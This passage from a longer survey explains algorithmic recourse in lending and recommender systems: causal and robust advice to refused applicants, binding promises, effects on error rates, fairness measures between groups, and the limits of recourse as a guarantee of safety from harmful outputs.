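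Jabbari's method predicts how far the cutoff will move, then chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for. It balances the total effort people must make against the share of refused people who succeed. In tests on four real datasets and two artificial ones, advice to reach the original cutoff required effort but led to hardly more acceptances than no advice. Giving everyone the same higher target often worked best at low and moderate success rates. Individual targets achieved the highest success rates but required more effort. In one test on census data, both approaches had a success rate of about 51%, but individual targets required nearly twice as much effort on average.

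Advising only a selected group also reduced wasted effort. In one artificial dataset, advising everyone who could reach their target more than doubled the effort people spent without success, while the share of refused people who succeeded rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. A lender using the selective policy would have to withhold advice from some people who could follow it, for the benefit of the rest. In a test on the Adult census data, the policy advised 84% of eligible men but only 67% of eligible women.

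Jabbari set the targets assuming that everyone would act. In a test on the German data where only half did, total cost halved but the success rate fell by only a third, from 31.2% to 20.9%, because those who acted faced less competition. These results apply where a budget or a fixed number of places limits approvals. A lender that approves everyone below a certain level of risk can approve all 50 people who get below it.

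### Holding the decision-maker to its advice

Robust advice protects applicants from changes in the model by requiring them to do more. A lender could instead bear the risk by promising to approve anyone who completes the advice within a set period, whatever its model then predicts. Wachter and colleagues suggested this kind of contract, and Upadhyay and colleagues cite them when they write that a lender must be able to honour the recourse it prescribes.

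Instead of keeping its old model running, the lender could write the conditions into the refusal letter and check them when the person reapplies. For example, the letter could require the applicant's income to reach $45,000 within two years while their debts stay below $5,000. The letter would have to specify which other features must stay the same. If all of them had to, the applicant could still be refused because one had drifted, and if none did, the lender would have to approve someone who had raised their income but lost control of their debts.

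The cost of these promises to the lender is the number of people who complete the recommended changes, times the share of them the new model would refuse, times the average loss on those loans. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 promises, 50 people complete the changes, the new model would refuse 20 of them, and loans to such people lose $500 on average. The promises then cost $10,000, or $10 each. If the lender had advised people to change something that doesn't affect repayment, far more of them might default. A binding promise therefore gives the lender a reason to recommend only changes that make people more likely to repay, and König and colleagues also advise recommending only such changes.

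*Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) analyses a different commitment, in which the decision-maker commits in advance to rejecting applicants who do not complete the action. In its economic model, a decision-maker offers recourse partly because the action makes applicants more productive. The decision-maker needs the commitment because it may still profit from accepting applicants who fail to complete the action, and applicants who expected to be accepted anyway would have less reason to act. The result depends on the action really making applicants more productive.

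When places are limited, a promise can also take places from other applicants. If the lender had guaranteed loans to the 50 people who reached 601, it would have had to fund 150 loans or turn away 50 people with scores at least as high. It could set aside places and limit its promises to match, but it would have to guess how many people will follow the advice. With 50 places set aside and an expected completion rate of 5%, it could make 1,000 promises. If 10% of those people followed the advice, it would owe 50 more loans than it had planned.

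## Whether acting on the advice improves a person's real situation

A lender can keep its promise to approve applicants who follow its advice and still harm some of them, because they may be unable to repay the loan. To find out whether the advice helps, the lender has to predict the causal effect of the recommended action on the other features the model uses and on the applicant's ability to repay.

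### How one change moves another

A *structural causal model* has one equation for each feature, giving the feature's value in terms of its direct causes and a hidden term for everything else that affects it. The matching *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect but does not show how large the effects are.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example with two features. An applicant earns $75,000 and has savings of $25,000. The lender approves anyone for whom

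salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000,

and this applicant's total is $200,000. If only one feature changes, approval requires a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But in this example people save 30% of their salary, so

savings = 0.3 × salary + u,

where u is the hidden term. To predict what a raise to $85,000 would do, Karimi and colleagues follow three steps:

1. Work out the applicant's hidden term from their present features: u = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500.
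2. Set the salary to 85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it: savings become 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The new total is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000, which is just enough, so a $10,000 raise would do rather than the $25,000 recommended when savings were ignored. The equation doesn't include time, so it doesn't show how long the extra $3,000 would take to build up. Beretta proposes using the causal graph to include such delays in the cost of an action.

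Side effects can also make advice fail. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need a raise of 0.5 units. But if people spend a share α of any raise, the applicant needs a raise of 0.5/(1 − α). That is 1 unit when α is 0.5 and 2.5 units when α is 0.8, and no raise is enough when α is 1.

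Karimi and colleagues prove that advice from a nearest counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the features it changes have no effect on other features. Otherwise, the person has to keep those other features from changing. For example, someone who gets a raise can refuse to spend any of it, but that is a second action with its own cost, which the usual cost function leaves out.

They also fitted equations to the German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years. Under the causal method, he would wait one year and ask for $800 less, which by the fitted equations would also shorten the loan by two months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected applicants, following the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than following the causal method with a logistic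 regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. People would save this effort only if the fitted equations were right, because the causal method relies on side effects, such as the shorter loan, that the applicant doesn't control.

### No guarantee without the true equations

Lenders seldom know the true equations describing how a person's features affect one another. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without these equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action which affects other features will lead to approval, no matter how much data they have or what type it is.

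Plečko and colleagues have a short example of the problem, which can be told as a story about a course. Suppose approval requires a test score of at least 1. Without the course, a person's score equals a hidden term u, and across the population u follows a bell curve centred on 0. Two equations are possible for people who take the course:

- score = 1 + u
- score = 1 − u

Under both equations, the scores of people who take the course form the same bell curve centred on 1, because a bell curve is symmetric. Even a randomised trial could not show which equation is correct, because it records each person's score with the course or without it, but not both. Yet for an applicant who now scores 0.5, the first equation predicts a score of 1.5 after the course and an approval, while the second predicts 0.5 and another refusal.

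This means an auditor can still prove that the reachable set contains an approved point, but cannot guarantee that taking the course will bring the applicant to it. A proof that no recourse exists still holds if the reachable set accounts for all the side effects.

As a substitute for a guarantee, Karimi and colleagues look for the cheapest action that will probably work. They treat the model's score after the action, h, as uncertain and require

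average of h ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of h.

For example, with γ = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the average score has to reach 0.6. A larger γ makes the advice safer and more demanding.

Two methods can estimate the scores an applicant might receive after acting on the advice. The individual-level method assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus a normally distributed hidden term. It averages over many functions that fit the data and estimates the applicant's own hidden terms. The group-level method makes no assumption about the form of the equations relating features to their causes. It takes people who match the applicant on every feature that the action cannot affect, and estimates how the action would turn out across that group. Both methods need the correct causal graph and assume that no hidden factor affects more than one feature.

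The table shows results for a logistic regression on simulated loan data with seven features. Validity is the share of people whom the model would approve under the true equations. Cost is the size of the change relative to each feature's range.

| How the method predicts effects | Validity | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8% |
| One set of linear equations fitted to data | 19% | 15.4% |
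| One set of nonlinear equations fitted to data | 41% | 15.6% |
| Individual probabilities | 100% | 18.0% |
| Probabilities for similar people | 94% | 23.7% |

Advice based on a single set of fitted equations required about as much effort as the correct advice but usually failed, probably because it aimed exactly at the threshold. With the other two classifiers in the test, it failed only 6% to 20% of the time. The individual method's advice required 14% more effort than the correct advice, and the group method's required 50% more. All the methods were given the correct causal graph, which a lender might not have.

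### The same person, a second time

The individual method assumes that a person's hidden terms stay the same after they act. Plečko and colleagues point out that recourse involves two decisions about the same person at different times, and that some hidden circumstances will have changed in between.

Their main example is a student who fails an exam and can attend office hours before retaking it. The score is

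attendance + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

and the pass mark is 1. Attendance is 1 or 0, and the other three terms are hidden, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that a student who did not attend scores 0. If nothing else changed, attending would raise the score to exactly 1, so the student would be certain to pass.

But two weeks later, the student has the same ability and different levels of stress and sleep. A university that knows only the first score and the student's attendance should estimate a 50% chance of passing after office hours. By the same calculation, a student who changes nothing has a 29% chance of passing the second time, because stress and sleep may be better. If half of the students who follow the advice pass, the advice accounts for only 21 of those 50 percentage points.

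More knowledge about the student can change the forecast a great deal. If the university knew that this student's ability was 1, the chance of passing after office hours would be 92%. (Plečko and colleagues print 76%, because they count the ability term once instead of twice.)

To make forecasts from ordinary records, which show each person once, they need two *post-recourse stability* conditions:

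- The hidden terms stay the same for features that the action does not affect.
- For features that the action does affect, the lasting part of the hidden term stays the same, and the changeable part comes from the same distribution as before.

The exam example meets both conditions if stress and sleep vary before the retake as they did before the first exam. It fails the second condition if students are typically more stressed and sleep less before a retake. When average stress rises by 1 and average sleep falls by 1, the chance of passing after office hours drops from 50% to 14%. Practice can also violate the second condition by raising the chance of passing, since people may do better on a standardised test the second time they take it.

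Under these conditions, the scores of students who attended office hours the first time show how scores would be distributed if everybody attended, but not which score each student would get. Plečko and colleagues use a number, τ, to measure how closely a person's rank among comparable people before acting matches their rank afterwards. At τ = 1 the rank stays the same, and at τ = 0 the first rank doesn't help predict the second. Nobody can estimate τ from records that show each person only once, so the auditor has to try several values and see how much the forecast changes.

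Paired records, which show the same people before and after they act, let an auditor estimate τ and test whether the model linking the two ranks fits. In the course example, if hidden terms lasted, a lender could check whether people who had scored 0.5 later scored 1.5 or 0.5. The impossibility proof assumes that nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, but paired records come close to showing both when little else has changed.

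With enough paired records, an auditor does not need the stability conditions and can predict each feature from its old value and from its causes before and after. In a linear version of this problem, if the old and new hidden terms have a correlation of ρ, using the old value multiplies the variance of the prediction error by 1 − ρ², which is 0.36 for a correlation of 0.8.

These records cover only people whom the lender refused and who then acted. Plečko and colleagues can correct for this selection if the choice to act depends only on recorded features, but not if it depends on something hidden, such as motivation. They tested the methods that use paired records on simulated pairs based on the HELOC home equity data, so the tests don't show how stable real applicants' circumstances are.

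### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

A forecast of approval can be accurate even if the applicant will not repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a change in the model's prediction, from *improvement*, a change in the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model to admit only visitors who are unlikely to have Covid. A visitor with a cough can get in by taking cough drops, which hide the symptom without treating the infection, whereas vaccination lowers the risk of having Covid.

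A method that accounts for how features affect one another can still recommend the cough drops, because it aims only at the prediction. König and colleagues therefore add the real outcome to the causal model and look for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(good outcome after a, given what is known about the person) ≥ target.

Only actions that affect a cause of the outcome can raise the probability that a person's real situation improves, so the method never recommends actions that only treat symptoms, such as taking cough drops. Like the probabilistic methods for acceptance, it has an individual version, which requires the full structural equations, and a group version, which requires only the causal graph and the assumption that there are no hidden common causes.

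Improvement-focused causal recourse deliberately does not require the current model to accept the person, because that would rule out actions that help, and might take less effort, when the model fails to recognise their effect. Instead, the method changes how a decision-maker such as a hospital judges people who have acted. A person's features after acting may not contain all the information the advice relied on, so the individual version also uses their earlier features in the new prediction. In the group version, the best ordinary model is enough. In simulations, the method led to both improvement and acceptance when the causal knowledge was correct.

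Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, change the model rather than the advice. They assume that a lender scores people with a weighted sum of features, and that each person chooses the action with the largest gain in score minus the effort required. Suppose the score gives one point for each unit of savings and one for each extra card account, but only savings affect repayment. If both take the same effort, people add equal amounts of each, and their scores rise by two points for every point that reflects a better ability to repay.

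The lender then retrains on the new data, and people respond to the new weights. Avasarala and colleagues look for a *stable* model, which stays the same when the lender retrains it on the responses it causes. They prove that repeated retraining leads to one if people respond weakly enough. By their estimates for two loan datasets, the proof applies only when the strength of the response is about 10⁻⁸ or less, but the experiments used strengths up to 15. Full retraining converged at every strength tested on credit records from Taiwan, but not at 5 or above on partly synthetic loan data. After people had acted, stable models predicted better than models trained without regard to those responses, and the advantage grew as responses became stronger.

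This is weaker evidence that people improved. The advice is still designed to raise the score, so it encourages real improvement only if retraining shifts weight onto features that affect the outcome. Under the formula for people's responses, everyone also changes by the same amount, wherever they start. With the squared-error training used in the experiments, a lender could cancel a uniform change by adjusting a constant in the score, which would leave the weights and the incentive to open useless accounts unchanged.

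### When recourse raises the error rate

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, ask whether a model makes more mistakes once people act on its advice. They start with the most accurate classifier possible, which approves people who are at least 50% likely to repay. Each refused person receives advice that would take them exactly to the cutoff, and some of them follow it. There are two extreme cases:

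- In the *compliant* case, people who reach the cutoff become as likely to repay as those who were already there, which is 50%.
- In the *defiant* case, their features change but their chance of repaying doesn't. They may have followed the advice in good faith.

Let m be the share of all applicants who are refused and then act, and let p be the share of them who would have repaid without acting. The theorem's formulas for the rise in the error rate then simplify to m(½ − p) in the compliant case and m(1 − 2p) in the defiant case. The classifier refuses only people who are less than 50% likely to repay, so p is below ½ and the error rate rises in both cases.

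Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, and 100 of those it refuses move just past the cutoff. Before moving, 30 of these 100 would have repaid a loan.

| The 100 people who act | Refused, with no recourse | Approved, odds unchanged | Approved, odds now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Would default | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions | 30 | 70 | 50 |

Without recourse, the lender wrongly refuses 30 of the 100 people. With recourse, it approves all 100. If their odds of repaying stay the same, it makes 70 mistakes, which adds four percentage points to its overall error rate. If their odds rise to 50%, it makes 50 mistakes, which adds two points. The error rate rises in the second case even though 20 more people can repay, because the lender has replaced refusals that were right 70% of the time with approvals that are right 50% of the time.

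In an example with two overlapping groups of equal size, Fokkema and colleagues calculate the model's error rate if everyone it refuses acts on the advice. The rate rises from about 12% to 31% in the compliant case and to 50% in the defiant case.

The result depends heavily on where the advice takes people. If the lender told the same 100 people to aim for a point where 80% of borrowers repay, and their chance of repaying rose to match, it would make 20 mistakes instead of 30. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that some methods send people beyond the cutoff, but note that these methods don't use the chance of repayment, so any benefit is luck. König and colleagues' method does use it, and a high enough target would prevent the rise in mistakes. Going further past the cutoff doesn't help if people's chance of repaying stays the same.

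The theorem also assumes that the decision to act depends only on features the lender can see, but applicants may know more about their own prospects. If 60 of the 100 who acted would have repaid, and acting did not change their odds of repaying, approving them all would reduce the mistakes from 60 to 40. For classifiers that are not perfectly accurate, Fokkema and colleagues show that in the defiant case errors rise or stay the same exactly when at least half of those who act would default. The compliant case has a similar condition, with a margin for how far the cutoff is from the point where half repay.

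The experiments assumed the compliant case and used a separate classifier to simulate whether people would succeed after acting. On census data, the average error rate rose in 28 of 30 combinations of classifier and recourse method. With Wachter and colleagues' method, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% for a logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for an ensemble of decision trees. On a credit dataset where only 7% of people belonged to the unfavourable class, the results varied too much to support a conclusion.

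A lender that expects people to act can also raise its cutoff in advance. Suppose it would normally approve scores of 600 or more, and everyone within 20 points of a cutoff will act to reach it. If the lender raises the cutoff to 620, people with scores from 600 to 619 climb to 620, while those below 600 are too far away to try. The lender approves the same people as before, so nobody gains access to credit, and some applicants have worked for a loan they would have got anyway. The lender gets safer borrowers only if the extra points reflect a real improvement in their odds of repaying.

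### What an approval is worth to the applicant

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse in its current form is "not reliably beneficial". They measure benefit by accuracy, so a wrong refusal counts as much as a default, and what a loan does for the person who gets it isn't counted. They note that the conclusions might differ if users and lenders had different losses.

Even for the lender, more errors don't always mean more losses. If the lender earns as much on a repaid loan as it loses on a default, which would justify a 50% cutoff, it breaks even on the 100 people whose odds of repaying rose to 50%, just as it did when it refused them. If their odds hadn't changed, the extra errors would lose it money, because 70 people would default and only 30 would repay.

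Let g be the value to an applicant of a loan they repay, and l the harm to them of one on which they default. Ignoring the effort of acting on the advice, recourse is worth 50g − 50l to the 100 people if their chance of repaying rises to 50%, so they gain as a group if g is greater than l. If their chance stays at 30%, recourse is worth 30g − 70l, and they gain only if g is more than about 2.3 times l. A loan for a car that gets somebody to a better job could be worth that much. But the 70 people who default would each have been better off if refused, and they may not have known their chance of repaying when they followed the advice.

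The case for access is stronger when failure would do the person little harm. An unqualified applicant who gets a job interview may lose only an afternoon, while a qualified applicant whom the model underrated may get a job. The case is also stronger when the model should not be making the decision at all. König and colleagues want advice to aim at improvement, but they accept that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task.

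## Whether recourse rules out biased treatment

A lender can give every refused applicant recourse, keep its promises, recommend only actions that help people repay, and still treat one group much worse than another. Suppose it approves anyone who scores at least 600, and applicants can gain two points a month for up to three years by paying down debt. It has refused 100 people from group A, who all score 598, and 100 from group B, who all score 552. People in group A need one month to get approved, while those in group B need two years.

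An auditor who checks feasibility gets the same result for all 200 people. Lawless and colleagues' test, which certifies whole groups, would also give both groups the same certificate because it doesn't account for how long recourse takes. To detect the difference, an auditor has to compare how hard recourse is for each group.

### Equal distance from approval

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, train classifiers so that refused people in different groups are equally far from approval on average. Without such a rule, they argue, a system could give one group "token recourse" while covertly discriminating. Let r(x) be the distance from a refused person's features x to the nearest point that the model approves. They require

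|average r(x) among refused people in A − average r(x) among refused people in B| ≤ ε.

In the example, the averages are 2 and 48 points, so this measure detects the problem.

Training for equal distance worked much better on the training data than on new people. With linear models, it reduced the gap by 52% to 90% on the training data of four datasets, but by only 0% to 29% on the test data. More flexible models reduced the test gap by 23% to 55%. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%.

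Two groups can have the same average distance to approval and still be treated unequally. Everyone in group A might need 10 points, while half of group B need 1 point and the other half need 19. Gupta and colleagues also use no action set, so a person may count as close to approval even if the only small change that would get them approved is one they cannot make, such as becoming younger. The same distance can also take some people much longer to cover. If both groups scored 576 and needed 24 more points, but members of A could gain 24 points a month and members of B only one, group A would need one month and group B two years.

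### Equal errors without equal recourse

Fairness audits often compare error rates between groups, but groups with equal error rates can have unequal recourse, and the reverse is also possible. The table shows an example of each. Every group has 100 people who would repay a loan and 100 who would not, and the model rejects all those who would not repay.

| | Equal errors, group A | Equal errors, group B | Equal recourse, group A | Equal recourse, group B |
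|---|---|---|---|---|
| People refused who would repay | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Months each refused person needs | 1 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Average months over the whole group | 0.5 | 12 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Average months over people who would repay | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |

The last two rows use measures from *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025). The first multiplies the average cost for refused people by the share of the group that the model refuses. The second, *social burden*, multiplies the average cost for wrongly refused people by the share of qualified people that the model refuses. Boxer and Neill's measure of burden also accounts for whom the model refuses.

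Barrainkua and colleagues object that refused people in two groups can face the same average cost even when far more people in one group have to act. On simulated data, a model trained with Gupta and colleagues' method gave two groups similar average costs, but one group had a higher cost overall because the model refused more of its members. Social burden covers the people with the strongest complaint, who have to do extra work only because the model made a mistake, but it ignores everyone the model refuses correctly. In the equal-errors case, it is zero for both groups, although refused people in group B need 24 times as long.

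They also criticise targets that only equalise a measure between groups, because a lender could meet such a target by making recourse harder for the better-off group. Their training method instead tries to lower the highest social burden of any group, without needing to know which group each person belongs to. They report that it lowered the burden for all groups without reducing overall accuracy.

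### The same person in another group

Distance also ignores the side effects of actions, such as savings that rise with income. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) replaces distance with the least effort needed for recourse, calculated using a structural causal model. Its group measure compares average effort between groups. Its individual measure compares the effort a person needs with the effort they would have needed if they had belonged to another group and their hidden terms had stayed the same. Individual unfairness is the largest such difference for anyone in the data.

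One of their examples has a single feature, income, measured relative to the cutoff for a credit card. In both groups, incomes follow a bell curve centred on the cutoff, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. The model approves half of each group and makes no errors. But people refused in the second group need an average raise of 1.6 units, compared with 0.8 in the first.

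The model in this example also passes a test called *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that each person would have got the same decision in the other group. Changing groups doubles or halves someone's distance from the cutoff but never moves them across it. Group membership can therefore affect how much work a person needs to do to reverse a decision, even when it doesn't affect the decision itself.

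In another example, recourse is unfair to every individual even though its average cost is the same for both groups. The model approves people who have some yes-or-no feature, and half of each group has it. But under the causal model, anyone with the feature would have lacked it in the other group, and vice versa. Every refused person would therefore have been approved without doing anything if they had belonged to the other group.

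von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that recourse is individually fair if the model uses only features that group membership does not influence, and if people's options and costs would be the same in either group. The second condition fails if, for example, one group faces discrimination when applying for the jobs that the advice recommends. The first can be expensive. In simulations with linear data, accuracy fell from between 86% and 90% to between 65% and 67%.

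A version that also used the hidden terms kept its accuracy, but the researchers gave it their true values, which a lender would have to infer. This version was individually fair but not fair to groups. In one simulation, the gap between groups in average recourse cost was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary model.

In the income example, the only way to equalise recourse by changing the model is to approve everyone or nobody. The researchers therefore consider changing people's circumstances. One option is to give 1.5 units of income to everyone in the second group who is more than 1.5 units below the cutoff. Nobody crosses the cutoff, but the average raise that refused people need falls from 1.6 to about 0.9 units. The subsidy creates a new unfairness because someone 1.6 units short ends up 0.1 short, while someone 1.4 units short gets nothing.

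### Effort and time

Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, start from the view that people should not lose out because of circumstances they did not choose, and that their effort should count. They propose two measures:

- *Effort-to-recourse* is the average total effort of people who were refused, acted and then succeeded. The auditor divides the disadvantaged group's figure by the advantaged group's.
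- *Time-to-recourse* is the average number of rounds these people took. The auditor subtracts the advantaged group's figure from the disadvantaged group's.

In the simulation, people compete for 100 places in each of 20 rounds. Both groups get places at nearly the same rate, so the results pass a common fairness test called *demographic parity*. The table shows the results when the weaker applicants in the disadvantaged group start three standard deviations behind those in the advantaged group.

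| Typical effort per round in the disadvantaged group | Effort ratio | Extra rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the other group's | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| Equal | 1.64 | 1.6 |
| Twice the other group's | 1.61 | −0.2 |

Disadvantaged people who typically worked twice as hard in each round succeeded only slightly sooner than the others. The two measures should also be read together. When both groups started from the same position but the disadvantaged group made half as much effort per round, the effort ratio was 0.94, which looks fair, but the disadvantaged group took 1.3 rounds longer.

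Bell and colleagues suggest giving each group places in proportion to its size. With equal effort and the same three-deviation gap, this reduced the effort ratio from 1.64 to 1.21 and almost eliminated the difference in time. But when the disadvantaged group worked twice as hard, the ratio rose from 1.61 to 1.67, although the paper's text describes an improvement. They also tried Gupta and colleagues' method, and in one experiment repeated retraining gradually reversed the model until people had to make their features worse to be accepted.

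Both measures count only people who eventually succeed. If five members of a group succeed after one round and 95 give up, the group's time-to-recourse is one round. Including the effort of people who never succeeded did not change the simulation's findings, but real applicants may give up sooner than simulated ones. "Effort" here means improvement in score, so someone who studies after a night shift gets the same credit for each point as someone with a private tutor.

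### An appearance of fairness

Dean and colleagues warn that an audit with a poor cost function can make an unfair system look fair. Barrainkua and colleagues give the example of advising every rejected student to retake a standardised test. The advice and its recorded cost are the same for everyone, but only some students can pay for tutoring and several attempts.

A poor cost function can exaggerate bias as well as hide it. In a case study on census data, von Kügelgen and colleagues found the largest individual difference in recourse cost for an older woman from outside the United States who worked 25 hours a week. The lowest-cost action that would have changed her prediction was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. If she had been a man from the United States, the lowest-cost action would have been to get a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5.

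Most of this difference comes from the choice of units. Each extra hour a week counts as one unit, so 67 extra hours cost 67, while a professional degree is only a few steps up the education scale. If the researchers had counted hours in tens, the 92-hour week would have cost 6.7, hardly more than the degree. The model may well treat the two people differently, but these costs do not show by how much.

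Costs can also mislead if the auditor overlooks personal constraints. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* tests this on partly synthetic loan data by randomly assigning each applicant a race that affects no other feature. When everyone could change the same four features, race made no difference to recourse. The researchers then let each person change only two. Most white applicants got a profile that favoured changing income and savings, while most non-white applicants got one that favoured changing the size or length of the loan.

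Non-white applicants now had higher recourse costs and received less plausible advice. The gap was widest for non-white women, because women already had higher costs than men. Because the researchers chose these profiles to create a difference, the experiment shows that an audit with universal rules can miss such a gap, but it does not estimate the gap's size among real borrowers.

In recommender systems too, Dean and colleagues accept that reachability does not by itself make a system less biased. They cite research that links popularity bias to recommending too few books by women, and in their own audit the films that failed tended to be unpopular. A bookshop with full availability could still show its actual customers hardly any books by women.

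### When the search misleads the auditor

Even with a good cost function, an auditor has to find the action that minimizes it for each person, and a weak search may miss that action more often for one group than another. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) compared three search methods on four credit datasets and one income dataset. All 3,357 counterfactuals they generated got the desired prediction, so checking validity alone would have found no difference between groups.

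The size of the changes did differ between groups, and the gap depended on the search method. One method copies the features of a similar person whom the model approves, and it significantly increased the burden on disadvantaged groups. Another tries many combinations of features and keeps the best, and its gaps were close to zero. The type of model made no statistically significant difference, although the result for distance was borderline (p = 0.058). Part of a measured gap can therefore come from the search method. If a dataset has few approved people who resemble a group's members, a method that copies approved people will recommend larger changes to that group than the model requires.

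Cavus and Yardimci also tested three ways of adjusting the training data to make predictions fairer, and found that fairer predictions did not reliably bring fairer recourse. Giving some records more weight increased the gap in recourse. They got the best results by duplicating or removing records near the approval boundary. On the income data, this brought the ratio of women's to men's rates of favourable predictions from about 0.33 to between 0.92 and 1.12. But among people who should have got a favourable prediction, the same ratio rose from about 0.92 to between 1.6 and 1.8. They do not discuss this increase, which took the ratio far outside the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that they treat as fair.

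A dishonest lender could deliberately exploit weak search methods. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes models trained on loan and crime data for this purpose. Several popular search methods found that the cost of recourse in these models was similar for two groups. After a small change to one group's inputs, the same methods found recourse for that group at a cost 2 to 20 times lower. The models were as accurate as ordinary ones, so their accuracy would not have alerted an auditor.

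The true minimum cost cannot jump in this way. If a low-cost route to approval starts very close to an applicant, they can make the small change first and then follow that route, provided the small change is open to them. The large drop in cost therefore means that the first search missed a lower-cost route. An exact solver, such as the one Ustun and colleagues use for linear models, would find it. Where exact methods are too slow, Slack and colleagues found that starting the search from randomly varied points, searching over fewer features and using simpler models could all make the results more reliable.

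### What a lack of recourse reveals

A lack of recourse under a generous action set is strong evidence that something is wrong, although recourse for everyone is only weak evidence of fairness. Checking for recourse can reveal groups that a model always rejects because of a combination of fixed traits. Suppose approval takes 10 points, and the features people can change are worth up to 20. The model subtracts 6 points for being a woman and another 6 for being under 25. Older women and young men can each reach 14 points, but young women can reach only 8, so the model rejects them whatever they do. An auditor who looked at women and young people separately would find some people with recourse in both groups and might miss the problem.

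The Pennsylvania sentencing score is a real example because it can never rate men aged 21 to 25 as low risk. The liver model that reportedly excluded young patients would be another. Proving that a model excludes a group requires no cost function or forecast of behaviour, and a lender cannot rebut the proof by pointing to applicants who tried harder.

Such a proof does not settle whether the exclusion is unlawful or unjustified. The fixed trait may be a past default rather than age or sex, and there may be a good reason to use it. The proof also does not show that anyone meant to discriminate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, similarly attributes unequal recourse costs to where a model's decision boundary lies relative to each group's features, not to intent.

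An auditor who compares costs also has to decide how to treat people without recourse, because they have no cost to average. Suppose everyone the lender refuses in group A needs five months to get approved, while in group B half need two months and half can never get approved. If the auditor averages only over people with recourse, group B appears better off, at two months to group A's five. The auditor should therefore report the share of each group without recourse before comparing costs among the rest.

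## Whether recourse rules out harmful outputs

A system can give every group equally easy recourse and still harm people, because recourse concerns only the outputs they want. An auditor can show that someone has recourse by finding one action that leads to a good output, but to show that the system is safe for that person, the auditor has to show that no permitted action leads to a harmful one.

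### Some action and no action

With A(x) as the person's action set, let G be the outputs they want and let H be the harmful outputs. The two claims are:

- *Recourse:* for at least one a in A(x), f(x + a) is in G.
- *Safety:* for every a in A(x), f(x + a) is outside H.

Recourse and safety from harmful outputs do not imply each other. Suppose a user of a video service wants cooking videos, and the catalogue also contains a video that promotes a dangerous diet. If the user's ratings can lead the service to recommend either one, the user has recourse but is not safe from the diet video. A service that shows everybody the same cartoon whatever they do would keep the user safe from that video, but would offer no recourse.

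Providing recourse can also conflict with ruling out harmful outputs. If a recommender has full availability, every item in the catalogue, including the harmful ones, can reach somebody. The extra dimension that Curmei and colleagues add to make every item reachable would make the diet video reachable too. More generally, adding an action to A(x) can create recourse and can break a guarantee of safety, but it cannot remove recourse or create such a guarantee. Even a button that blocks diet videos does not make the user safe in this sense, because they can choose not to press it.

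Users can normally choose to do nothing, so a proof of safety has to cover the default feed, but a proof of recourse does not. Suppose 1,000 users each see ten harmful videos a week, and a control removes 90% of them for anyone who uses it. All 1,000 users have recourse, but if only 100 use the control, weekly views of harmful videos fall from 10,000 to just 9,100. Those 100 probably also had to see some harmful videos before they knew what to block.

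### Filter bubbles and toxic content

Dean and colleagues write that recourse does not fix toxic content or filter bubbles, in which a system keeps showing people material like what they already watch, so they rarely see anything else. Part of the background to their work was criticism of YouTube for promoting disturbing children's videos and drawing viewers towards extreme political content. According to figures they cite, over 70% of YouTube views came from recommended videos. YouTube had earlier ranked videos by expected views, which favoured already popular videos, before switching to expected watch time. Both targets affect what people see by default, and an audit of possible outcomes does not measure this.

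Recourse is at least relevant to filter bubbles, because a user cannot leave a bubble by rating videos if no rating would bring up anything outside it. But a user who can leave may never try, or may use the same controls to make the feed narrower. The audit by Dean and colleagues also covers only one round of ratings, while a bubble forms over many.

It is also unclear how much harm filter bubbles do. Studies that Dean and colleagues cite found that personalisation had a limited effect on political polarisation and could broaden what people read. Those studies compared personalised feeds with cable news or well-known publishers, and that comparison is less useful when algorithms sort everything by default.

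For toxic content, the aim is to make fewer outputs reachable. The simplest method is to remove harmful videos from the candidates before ranking, so that no rating can make the system recommend them. This works only for videos the service has identified as harmful. The geometry of the item vectors gives weaker protection, because a video inside the convex hull can still rank second, or move up once the user has seen the videos ranked above it.

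If the system picks partly at random, maximum reachability is the upper limit on how often a video can appear. An auditor who wants this limit to be high for a documentary should want it to be low for the diet video.

### Proving that a bad state is out of reach

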